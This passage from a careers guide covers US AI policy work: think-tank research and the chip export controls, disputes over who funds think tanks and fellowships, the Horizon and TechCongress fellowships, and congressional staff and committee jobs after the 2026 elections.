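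Aides may then ask for draft text, which is slow, careful work. A definition of "remote access" has to cover a Chinese military laboratory renting 10,000 chips through a shell company, but not a student in Shanghai using an American chatbot. Most think tanks are tax-exempt charities, which may do only limited lobbying for specific bills but can comment freely on the rules that agencies propose. RAND says it does not advocate specific policies, so its researchers compare options instead.

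Most of these drafts are never used, or sit in a folder until something happens. Then an aide with a day to find a workable idea will call someone who has been useful before. Moss compares the work to venture capital because so many attempts fail, and he warns that boasting about a success can ruin the relationship that produced it.

### What employers look for and how to show it

Research experience is the most important qualification for research posts, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*. A university project, internship or independent paper can count. Think tanks also want people who can write clearly for non-experts, work quickly with incomplete information and take criticism. Some posts require technical knowledge of AI, and it is an advantage for many others.

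Applicants show most of this through writing samples. CSET asked analyst applicants for one sample of at least two pages and accepted class papers. Candidates for the fellow position had to submit two samples, preferably policy research they had written alone. They also had to name a recent development in advanced AI and explain why it mattered for policy.

A strong writing sample might be a two-page memo to the official who oversees chip exports that proposes one change and responds to the best objection to it. It would show that the applicant knows who has the authority to act, which a 30-page seminar paper usually doesn't. People who lack a sample can write one and ask researchers they respect for comments. If a month or so of this brings little encouragement or progress, 80,000 Hours advises against spending much more time working alone and suggests looking for a mentor or a fellowship.

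Deep expertise matters less than many technical people suppose. Moss works on nuclear power without knowing any nuclear engineering, and asks engineers when he needs to. He looks for curiosity and humility in applicants, who answer three questions. His staff read the answers without seeing names or CVs. He leads a small organisation, though, and a RAND team that evaluates biological risks from AI needs expertise as well as curiosity.

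Moss suggests that candidates also test the employer by asking an interviewer what a particular op-ed was meant to achieve. Naming the Senate aide who called about it shows that the interviewer has a plan, and admitting that nothing happened at least shows honesty. An interviewer who treats publication itself as the achievement probably works at a think tank that pays little attention to results.

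### Did CSET bring about the chip export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. People who argue that AI think tanks matter often cite these controls. According to an account by 80,000 Hours that favours CSET, the think tank's researchers studied export controls from 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and testified to Congress about how useful hardware controls might be. CSET's founding director later became a technology and national security adviser to the president.

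CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* through Brookings in April 2020. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* cites it among other papers. China could design advanced chips but needed foreign machines to make them, and the most important suppliers were in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) recommended that the three countries jointly restrict exports of these machines, so that China would have to keep buying advanced chips from abroad. It recommended narrower limits on the chips themselves, aimed at harmful uses and users.

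Some of these people then joined the government. Jason Matheny, the founding director, went to the White House in 2021 but had left to run RAND by the time the rule came out. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, also went to the White House that year and took charge of technology on the National Security Council staff. Khan joined that staff too.

CSIS explained soon afterwards that the rule worked at four points in the supply chain. It cut China off from the most powerful AI chips, American software for designing such chips, American machines for making them, and American parts for building those machines. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that had both processing power above a set threshold and very fast connections to other chips, which matter because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together. The controls also applied to foreign factories, because the US government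 claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. US citizens and residents needed a licence to help certain advanced Chinese chip plants.

The restrictions on machines resemble what Khan had recommended. But the United States acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands did not agree to follow until 2023. The limits on AI chips were also much broader than he had proposed.

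These ideas had several sources besides CSET's papers. According to CSIS, most of the rule's legal tools already existed, and the rule was new in how it combined them. The government had used its claimed authority over foreign-made goods against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020) described the controls on chips and equipment already in force. Before CSET published its proposals, officials in Trump's first administration had pressed the Dutch to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Other think tanks were making similar recommendations, including CNAS, which called for deeper controls on equipment in cooperation with allies.

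Most plausibly, CSET trained people who understood the chip supply chain, and several of them were working in relevant government offices when the administration decided to act. They may have helped produce the rule faster or made it more precise, but nobody has shown how different it would have been without them. If their influence came mainly from the jobs they moved to, the case supports using a think tank as preparation for government more than writing reports.

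Even a researcher who could take full credit for the rule might be dissatisfied with what followed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China. The Commerce Department judged them nearly as good for training AI models, according to CSIS (2025), and tightened the rule in October 2023. More updates followed in December 2024 and January 2025. Another CSIS analysis, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the controls had sped up China's efforts to replace American chipmaking tools, at the expense of the companies that sell those tools.

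In its last days, Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. Trump's administration then rescinded it, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), a critique by the technology policy think tank ITIF. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than those China had previously been allowed to buy. By November 2026 the official in charge of export controls was pressing his staff to approve these sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

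That same month the Commerce Department tightened a different part of the export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy a top Nvidia chip had been able to rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). A new rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Export-control specialists, including those who want fewer controls, still have plenty of work four years after the original rule.

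### What political scientists have measured

Political scientists also struggle to work out who deserves credit. For *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), Andrew Rich interviewed 135 people at think tanks, in government and at funding organisations. He concluded that the number of think tanks had more than quadrupled since the 1970s but that their influence had not grown in proportion. Many of the newer ones had obvious ideological aims and marketed themselves aggressively, which made officials trust experts less. Rich also found that research was most likely to matter early, while policymakers were still defining the problem, but that think tanks put much of their effort into commenting on debates that were nearly over.

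In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), Donald Abelson compared think tanks by their media mentions and appearances before Congress, but cautioned that these measure visibility better than influence. A senator may quote a report to defend a decision already made, and a private memo may change a regulation without any press coverage. More recently, E. J. Fagan argued in *The Thinkers* (2024) that party-aligned think tanks have helped to push Republicans and Democrats apart, which would be a kind of influence that some applicants may not want.

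Rich and Abelson wrote long before AI became a major political issue, and there is no good estimate of how much difference a typical AI think tank makes. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research, which takes a long time to show results, may turn out to be useless. Both this warning and Moss's experience are consistent with a few large successes and many failures. Someone who needs regular proof of being useful may therefore find the work frustrating.

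### Do funders shape the conclusions?

Critics say that think tanks tell donors what they want to hear. A donor can influence research without dictating its conclusions, by paying for work on one question and ignoring another. A fellow whose contract ends in 18 months may also hesitate to upset the organisation most likely to renew it.

CNAS reports that four donors each gave it $500,000 or more in the year to September 2025: Amazon, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, Coefficient Giving and the Pentagon's AI office. The Japanese embassy was in the next donation band down. CNAS researchers write about military spending, AI and alliances in Asia, so all five donors have a stake in their conclusions, which creates potential conflicts of interest.

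Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute examined the funding of 50 leading foreign policy think tanks in *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025). Foreign governments had given them more than $110 million over five years, and major defence companies more than $34 million. Over a third of the think tanks disclosed no donors. The Quincy Institute campaigns for a more restrained foreign policy and is a rival of many of the think tanks it examined, but its figures come largely from their own disclosures. The figures show who gave money but not whether it changed any think tank's conclusions.

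In AI policy, much of the criticism concerns Coefficient Giving, a foundation particularly worried about catastrophic risks. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI, and that the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The foundation also launched CSET, supports CNAS and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose list of recommended employers includes RAND and CSET. People who oppose new AI rules see a single donor creating the appearance of a consensus. The foundation's defenders can reply that few others were willing to pay for this research in 2019, and that companies with billions of dollars at stake have far more money to spend arguing the opposite.

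RAND answers that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever sponsors it. It has more than 380 funders, publishes a list of the larger ones and got $2.9 million from the private sector in the 2025 fiscal year, or 0.6% of its revenue. This is a good defence against the charge that companies control RAND, but it is less convincing for CAST, which relies on donors much more than RAND as a whole does. CNAS takes no institutional positions and says it keeps sole editorial control over its work.

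Disclosure is limited even at institutes that name their donors. CNAS's top donation band has no upper limit, so a reader can't tell whether Amazon gave $500,000 or several times that. RAND names donors who gave at least $100,000 but doesn't list how much each one gave. Neither list connects every gift to the reports it paid for, which a reader would need to know to judge a particular paper.

At a final interview, an applicant can reasonably ask for more detail about funding than the public gets, including who pays for the post, when the grant runs out and whether funders see drafts before publication. The most revealing question is probably whether anyone on the team has published something a major donor disliked and, if so, what happened to them.

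## Entering through a policy fellowship

A policy fellowship is a paid, fixed-term placement in a government office or a think tank, and a third party often pays the salary. It suits people who know a technology well but have no contacts in Washington. The organisers teach fellows how government works and introduce them to offices that want help.

### Why outsiders pay for government staff

Fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors. It attributes this to slow, confusing hiring and salaries well below those in industry. In Congress, each House member also has a fixed budget and a legal limit on permanent staff, so an office that hires an engineer has to do without someone else. If a nonprofit pays the engineer, the office only has to provide a desk and a supervisor.

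Executive branch agencies usually take fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend people to agencies while continuing to pay them. House and Senate offices take fellows under their own ethics rules.

Some fellowship organisers want the government to take over their work eventually. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, started a digital services fellowship in 2020, and the House later created and funded its own permanent team. TechCongress then tried the same approach in the executive branch, with a one-off fellowship that paid $190,000 a year. According to TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, fellows would start in August or September 2024 and help agencies carry out Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than halfway through their year. A change of president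 can therefore disrupt a fellow's project even when the salary is privately funded.

### The Horizon Fellowship, step by step

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* gives Horizon's terms for the class of 2027.

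Horizon's fellowship has three levels. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no doctorate, and can be placed only at think tanks. Fellows have at least three years of relevant work or a doctorate. Senior fellows, a level added for 2027, typically have 12 or more years of work, including extensive leadership experience. Applicants at every level need to know their technology, but they don't need policy experience.

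Horizon opened its 2025 class to citizens, green-card holders and foreign students with temporary permission to work after a US degree, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Each host organization's citizenship rules still apply, so a foreign graduate's realistic choice is a think tank.

Each applicant chooses one track: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. The deadline for the 2027 class was 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

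Training is remote and part-time from January to March, so fellows can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an earlier programme with nearly the same design, took about seven to ten hours a week.

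Fellows then have April and May to find a host. They decide which offices to approach, and the offices choose whom to take. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps fellows prepare for interviews. It reports that nearly all its fellows find a place and that most get several offers. At Open Philanthropy, all 15 finalists in the first year found one, but the rules required anyone who failed to match in time to leave the programme. Horizon's salary starts only when the placement does, so it is risky for fellows to resign from a job before they have a placement.

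Most placements begin in the summer. The host supervises the fellow and decides on the work. Past hosts include the Commerce Department, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Foundation for American Innovation. Fellows and senior fellows stay for 12 months and junior fellows for six. Either term may be renewable.

Horizon fellows earn $130,000 a year, up from $113,000 for the previous class, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000. Junior fellows earn $78,000 a year, or about $39,000 for six months. Horizon also provides $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. A mid-level fellow therefore earns about as much as a research fellow at CSET.

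The main drawback is the wait. Someone who missed the August 2026 deadline would, if Horizon keeps to the same calendar, apply in August 2027 and start work in the summer of 2028. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is a faster option for experienced people and places them in federal offices for a year. Its last deadline was 22 July 2026, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026). People who need a few months of funding or advice rather than a placement can apply to Horizon's Career Accelerator, a virtual programme that runs from September to May. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) lists intended applicants including final-year undergraduates looking for a first job and mid-career professionals who need support for three to 12 months while they change fields.

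### How the other programmes compare

TechCongress works only with Congress. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, its fellows spend three weeks learning congressional procedure and three weeks finding an office, and every fellow so far has found one. TechCongress (2025) aimed to recruit 20 people for 2026 but placed 15. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight with Democrats, six with Republicans and one with the House Appropriations Committee. One fellow works on export controls for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

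The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships since 1973. They are open to scientists of all kinds, so an AI specialist competes with biologists and chemists. Other scientific societies pay for some of the fellows in Congress. The American Physical Society, for example, offered $88,992 for a year starting in September 2026, according to Illinois Physics' *Now Open*. Agencies generally pay for the AAAS fellows they host, so those fellowships are more exposed to federal budget cuts.

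Fellows at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, develop policy proposals on subjects such as how the government should evaluate advanced models before using them (FAS, *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026). GovAI's fellows each carry out a research project of their choice under a supervisor (GovAI, *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, 2026). Both fellowships can produce a writing sample and useful contacts, but neither is a substitute for a year inside a government office.

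| Programme | Who can apply | Host | Length | Pay | Cohort | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | People with expertise in a new technology, at any career stage | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 6 or 12 months, renewable | $78,000 to $190,000+ a year | Over 100 fellows and alumni in total | 2027 applications closed in August 2026 |
| TechCongress | Citizens and DACA recipients with technical knowledge and either 2 years' work or a recent graduate degree | Congress | About 10 or 12 months | $78,000 or $100,600 a year | 15 in 2026 | 2028 applications open in summer 2027 |
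| AAAS | Citizens with a science doctorate, or an engineering master's and 3 years' work | Congress, agencies | 12 months from September | $88,992 for the physics society's fellowship | Usually over 100 before 2025 | Physics society recruited for September 2026 |
| FAS AI safety | People who want to develop a policy proposal | FAS | Check next call | Check next call | Check next call | 2026 fellows announced in October |
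| GovAI Washington | People who want to do AI governance research | GovAI | 3 months | Check next call | About 15 | Two rounds held by November 2026 |

DACA recipients are people who came to the United States illegally as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

An engineer with five years' experience would earn $130,000 for a year at Horizon. TechCongress (2026) would pay the same person at an annual rate of $78,000, but the placement runs only from January to October, so they would earn about $65,000. TechCongress has a shorter wait between applying and starting work. Its deadline for the 2027 class was 25 June 2026, and fellows start in early January, about six months later.

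New graduates with only a bachelor's degree have fewer options. TechCongress doesn't accept them without work experience, even if they have done internships, and Horizon places them only at think tanks. Someone who wants to work in Congress straight after college will usually do better applying for an ordinary junior job there.

### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows

On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management to end the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which some career guides still list. For decades it had been the federal government's main entry programme for people with graduate degrees. Fellows spent two years in an agency, which could then give them a permanent job without a new competition.

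He could do this alone because earlier presidents had created and maintained it by executive order. More than 500 fellows and alumni have since signed the Presidential Management Alumni Association's *Congressional Letter*, which asks Congress to pass the TALENTS Act and write the programme into law. The nearest government-run alternative for technologists is Tech Force, which recruits them for temporary jobs in agencies.

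### How often fellows stay in policy

The programmes report high placement rates. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in 2026 that over 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Its figure a year earlier was 100%, but that also included people who had gone to graduate school, so some of the apparent fall may come from a change of definition.

TechCongress's figures also depend on which jobs it counts. In one description of the fellowship, it reported that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. In its answers to applicants, it estimates that about a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-focused jobs. These figures are consistent only if "public sector" includes nonprofits. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) uses the narrowest measure,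 reporting that 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff.

Even an accurate count can't show what a fellowship achieved. People who apply already want to work in policy, and selectors choose the ones they expect to succeed, so many would probably have found policy jobs anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows, who all said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. But they had just benefited from the programme, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

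A better test compares fellows with people who nearly became fellows. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a Harvard study of a public-service fellowship, followed fellows and similarly motivated finalists over time. It found that the fellowship increased government employment, but found no evidence that it made fellows more likely to have a job of any kind or to be studying. This is reasonable evidence that fellowships can help people get into government. But the study counted any federal, state or local government job, so it doesn't show how much Horizon or TechCongress improves an applicant's chance of working on AI.

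Older technology fellowships had more trouble keeping people in government. Sarah Schacht studied three of them, including the Presidential Innovation Fellows, over various periods between 2011 and 2019. She concluded that they needed to do more to retain fellows afterwards, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. Horizon and TechCongress may do better because they help fellows look for their next job. Horizon's reported rate is also easier to reach because it includes jobs outside government.

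### The dispute over who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which described Politico's findings, the three senators Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on to lead work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

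Critics charged that the foundation was secretly pushing Congress to worry about long-term dangers from AI and neglect rules that would restrict technology companies now. They also charged that the companies themselves benefited, since the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro saw the fellowships as a way for Silicon Valley to influence officials from the inside.

The evidence for secrecy is weak. Open Philanthropy had publicly advertised its own fellowship, named the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as a top priority, and invited people who shared that interest to apply. But this also supports part of the first charge, because a foundation that chooses people who share its concerns has little need to tell them what to do once they are in a senator's office.

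The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the dispute over Horizon in late 2025. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a possible threat to human survival. Horizon responded in the article that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct fellows' work. An unnamed source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI.

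The Washington Examiner also reported that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million and that Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife run both organisations. Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, which makes it hard to portray the programme as a tool of one party.

One of those offices belonged to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most powerful chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether its Horizon fellow had helped shape the bill. The senator may equally have wanted a fellow because he was already working on chips. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text.

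Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. The existing rules deal mainly with personal gain. TechCongress makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflicts, covering investments, consulting work, board seats and a partner's financial interests. Fellows in Congress must also follow House or Senate rules on gifts, solicitation and payment for speeches, and may have to disclose their finances. These rules would cover a fellow who owned Nvidia shares while drafting a bill on chip exports, but they are much less clear about a fellow paid by a foundation that wants strict export controls and won't make money from them.

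Corporate funding of fellowships raises the same question. In December 2023 Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, placed through the AAAS. Five large technology firms also spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Fellows have closer access than lobbyists, who have to ask for a meeting, because they attend staff meetings and may write the senator's briefing.

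TechCongress has tried to protect its independence from funders by refusing corporate donations and capping each funder's share of its budget at 20%. It also promises that funders have no say in choosing fellows or offices. These rules are a stronger safeguard than a general assurance of independence, although donors with similar views could still together provide most of the budget.

Despite the dispute, members of both parties took new fellows in 2026, and Horizon has added its senior level. Applicants should still be ready to explain to a suspicious chief of staff who pays their salary.

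### What makes an application succeed or fail

TechCongress publishes more about its selection process than most fellowships do. Reviewers don't see applicants' names. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, they score each application on motivation, qualifications and ability to explain technical subjects to people without technical training. The strongest applicants then have a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute one, and TechCongress sends them a guide to each.

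The written application includes two essays and a policy memo. Suppose an applicant has spent three years testing whether AI models can help someone make a dangerous virus. A memo full of test scores would show expertise but might be hard to follow. A better memo would explain what the tests can and can't detect, then suggest what a law requiring the tests would have to define.

Applicants often rule themselves out because they have never worked in policy. Aleena Khan, who helps run TechCongress's selection process, considers outside experience an advantage for many fellows. Her *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026) describes past fellows who were journalists, geneticists and economists. Horizon values knowledge above formal credentials and counts coursework, research projects, policy writing and serious self-study as evidence of it.

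AI-written essays are a common weakness. TechCongress permits AI tools, and Khan thinks they can help with brainstorming and editing, particularly for the memo. But she notices when applicants use them to answer personal questions, and doing so prevents reviewers from learning why someone wants to work in Congress.

TechCongress avoids candidates who want to advance one particular policy, whether that is licensing advanced models or preventing any regulation of them. One reason is that a congressional fellow may have to cover privacy, energy and online safety as well as AI. TechCongress also warns that fellows rarely get a law passed during their placement, so an applicant who promises to do so probably doesn't understand the job. It prefers people who can explain how the year fits into their career.

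Horizon applicants can pick only one track, so the choice matters. Open Philanthropy's old criteria are a useful guide to choosing. It wanted congressional fellows who would enjoy fast, political work on many subjects, and executive-branch fellows who could manage relationships within and between offices. Think tank fellows had to be able to finish research projects on their own.

Even good candidates should expect rejections. FAS had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship, so it would have turned down 99% of them even if it had accepted 37. It makes sense to apply to several programmes, and the deadlines are spread out enough to allow it. In the latest round, applications closed in June for TechCongress, in July for Horizon's rapid fellowship and in August for Horizon's main fellowship. The physics society's last deadline was in November 2025.

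## Working on the staff of Congress

Fellows usually work in Congress for a year while an organization outside Congress pays them. Permanent aides do much the same work, but a member of Congress hires and can dismiss them. Most of these jobs require few formal credentials, so Congress suits people who would rather start work at 22 than get a graduate degree first.

### From answering phones to drafting bills

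Every member has a personal office. Interns and staff assistants answer the phones, greet visitors and give tours of the Capitol. Legislative correspondents draft replies to voters' letters. Legislative assistants each cover a set of issues. They brief the member, meet lobbyists, recommend votes and draft bills on those issues. A legislative director supervises them, and a chief of staff runs the office.

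| Post in a House personal office | Median pay in 2025 (2026 dollars) | Median time in post, 2006 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | $61,643 | 11 months |
| Legislative correspondent | $62,921 | 10 months |
| Legislative assistant | $80,110 | 14 months |
| Legislative director | $122,657 | 20 months |
| Chief of staff | $190,046 | 34 months |

The pay figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). They cover only people who kept the same title in one office all year, so new hires may earn less. The minimum salary is $45,000. The times in post come from an older Congressional Research Service study, which measured how long people had held their jobs as of 31 March each year. Many stayed on after that date, so their total time in post was longer.

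Median pay for staff assistants, an entry-level job, rose 34% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, while median pay for chiefs of staff fell 7%. But a staff assistant earns about $10,000 less than the lowest salary CSET advertised for a research analyst.

80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two to three years. But Omar Awan, a former House official who now runs a website on congressional careers, found that only 13% of House interns since 2009 had stayed or returned. Many interns are students who never planned to stay, but the junior jobs above an internship are also getting harder to find. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that the House had about 1,883 staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides in 2016 but only 1,574 in 2025. Offices with flat budgets have been using interns instead, more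 than 5,750 of them in 2025. An intern who wants a permanent job should start looking early, and in other offices too.

The House's job service, HVAPS (2026), publishes vacancies in a weekly bulletin. In May, Representative Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, advertised there for a legislative counsel or policy adviser with a background in the work of the Homeland Security, Judiciary and Appropriations committees. Applicants needed two years' experience as a legislative aide or in a similar permanent post. Ivey preferred a law degree or another advanced degree but didn't require one.

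The House publishes every employee's pay each quarter, so applicants can look up what an office pays before they negotiate. Roll Call (2026) reported that few junior staff know how their pay compares with that of people in other offices. Omar Awan, a former official, told a House subcommittee that each office sets its own pay without a reliable benchmark (*Testimony of Omar Awan*, 2026).

Turnover also varies widely between offices. LegiStorm, a company that collates congressional data, calculates a turnover index that gives more weight to the departure of highly paid staff. In 2025 the index averaged 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate. The worst House office's index was about five times the House average, so it makes sense to check an office's record and talk to former staff before accepting an offer.

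### Moving to a committee

Committee staff specialise in the subjects their committee covers and do most of the bill drafting. The chair hires the majority's staff, and the ranking member, who leads the other party on the committee, hires the minority's. A common route is to work for a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee, where the jobs are better paid and harder to get.

The main policy job is "professional staff member". On House committees its median pay in 2025 was $129,509, according to the Congressional Research Service. The median was $149,718 for counsels, who are lawyers, and $174,664 for senior professional staff members. Staff directors, who run the committee's staff, earned about the legal maximum, which is $228,000 in 2026. The median for "minority professional staff members" was $103,657. Some of these medians come from very few people, so small differences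 mean little. On Senate committees the median professional staff member earned $111,404 in 2024 (in 2025 dollars).

An engineer with ten years' experience should probably seek a fellowship through TechCongress or Horizon, which leads directly to policy work, rather than start as a staff assistant.

### Which offices have the most influence

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours ranks Senate offices above House offices, committees above personal offices, and the majority party above the minority. There are only 100 senators, so each has more bargaining power over votes and usually a larger, more specialised staff. Senate rules also let a single senator delay a bill. Committees rewrite bills and decide which ones go forward, and the majority party chooses the committee chairs and sets the agenda.

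These rules work best when the member cares about AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill on the Commerce Department's testing centre, is one of 435 representatives, but he has a master's degree in AI. One of his aides could easily do more on AI than an aide to a senator who leaves the issue to others.

The case for working for the majority party is weakest on committees where the parties write bills together. On 8 December 2026 the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, jointly released the text of the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). A minority aide on that committee has a reasonable chance of getting a paragraph into law, unlike a majority aide on a committee that passes nothing.

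### The committees that matter most for AI

A general law on AI would probably have to go through the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Senate committee covers AI research, industry standards and competition with China, while the House committee covers commercial regulation and consumer protection. The House Science Committee oversees the national laboratories, which run some of the government's largest supercomputers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

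The two Armed Services Committees oversee autonomous weapons and military purchases of AI. They also write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which makes them useful to people who work on largely non-military subjects. The Intelligence Committees deal with foreign AI programmes and cyber operations, and their staff need security clearances.

80,000 Hours thinks people underestimate the Appropriations Committees, which decide how much money agencies get. An aide there who persuaded members to double the testing centre's budget would change what it can test, without needing a new AI law.

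The Senate Judiciary Committee deals with deepfakes, AI safety and biased algorithms. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but most of the subcommittee's AI work concerns copyright and patents. Someone who wants to work on catastrophic risks could easily choose the subcommittee by mistake.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which 80,000 Hours leaves out, matter for anyone interested in chips because they have jurisdiction over export controls.

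### Who is hiring after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reports an early count of 220 House seats for the party and 53 in the Senate, including two independents. Democrats will then chair every committee, hire the majority staff and be able to issue subpoenas.

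The day after the midterm election, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee were advertising for lawyers and professional staff (Raw Story, 2026, *House Judiciary Committee begins hiring investigators day after Dem midterm blowout*). Committees planning to investigate the Trump administration especially want lawyers (Macagnone, 2026, *Now hiring*). Agency experience is also useful, since someone who has processed export licences at the Commerce Department knows which records to ask for. Lawmakers have encouraged former agency employees to apply for thousands of congressional jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*).

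New members have to hire an entire staff. Democrats took more than two dozen House seats from Republicans, and each representative can employ up to 18 permanent staff, so those seats alone could account for more than 400 jobs. Some of these jobs will go to campaign workers, and others will be in the home district rather than Washington.

Several of the planned investigations concern AI. In late November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Democrats also plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

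By custom, the House majority gets about two-thirds of the money for committee staff, so a Republican team whose share falls to one-third may have to cut its payroll by half. Experienced Republican aides will then compete for the remaining posts, making 2027 a difficult year for a newcomer to join a Republican committee staff. Republican members' personal offices will still need junior staff.

Democrats won't be able to pass laws alone. Trump can veto bills, and a Senate majority of 53 is short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most of them. Investigations need neither his signature nor Republican votes, so the new majority's aides may get more done through hearings and subpoenas than through AI bills. Must-pass bills, such as the NDAA, will still need support from both parties.

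### How limits on investment in Chinese AI became law

Export controls restrict the sale of chips to China but don't stop an American investor from funding a Chinese AI company. In 2021 Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed a government committee that could review and block American investment in a wide range of Chinese industries, including AI. Business groups objected that the proposal was too broad. The House included a version in a large bill on competition with China, but negotiators dropped it from the final law in 2022.

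The sponsors' 2023 version was much narrower. It only required investors to notify the Treasury Department about deals in AI and a few other advanced technologies, and no longer let the government block them. The Senate added it to its NDAA by 91 votes to 6. Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules for whole industries. The proposal didn't survive negotiations between the chambers, which shows that a determined House chair can defeat a measure with overwhelming Senate support.

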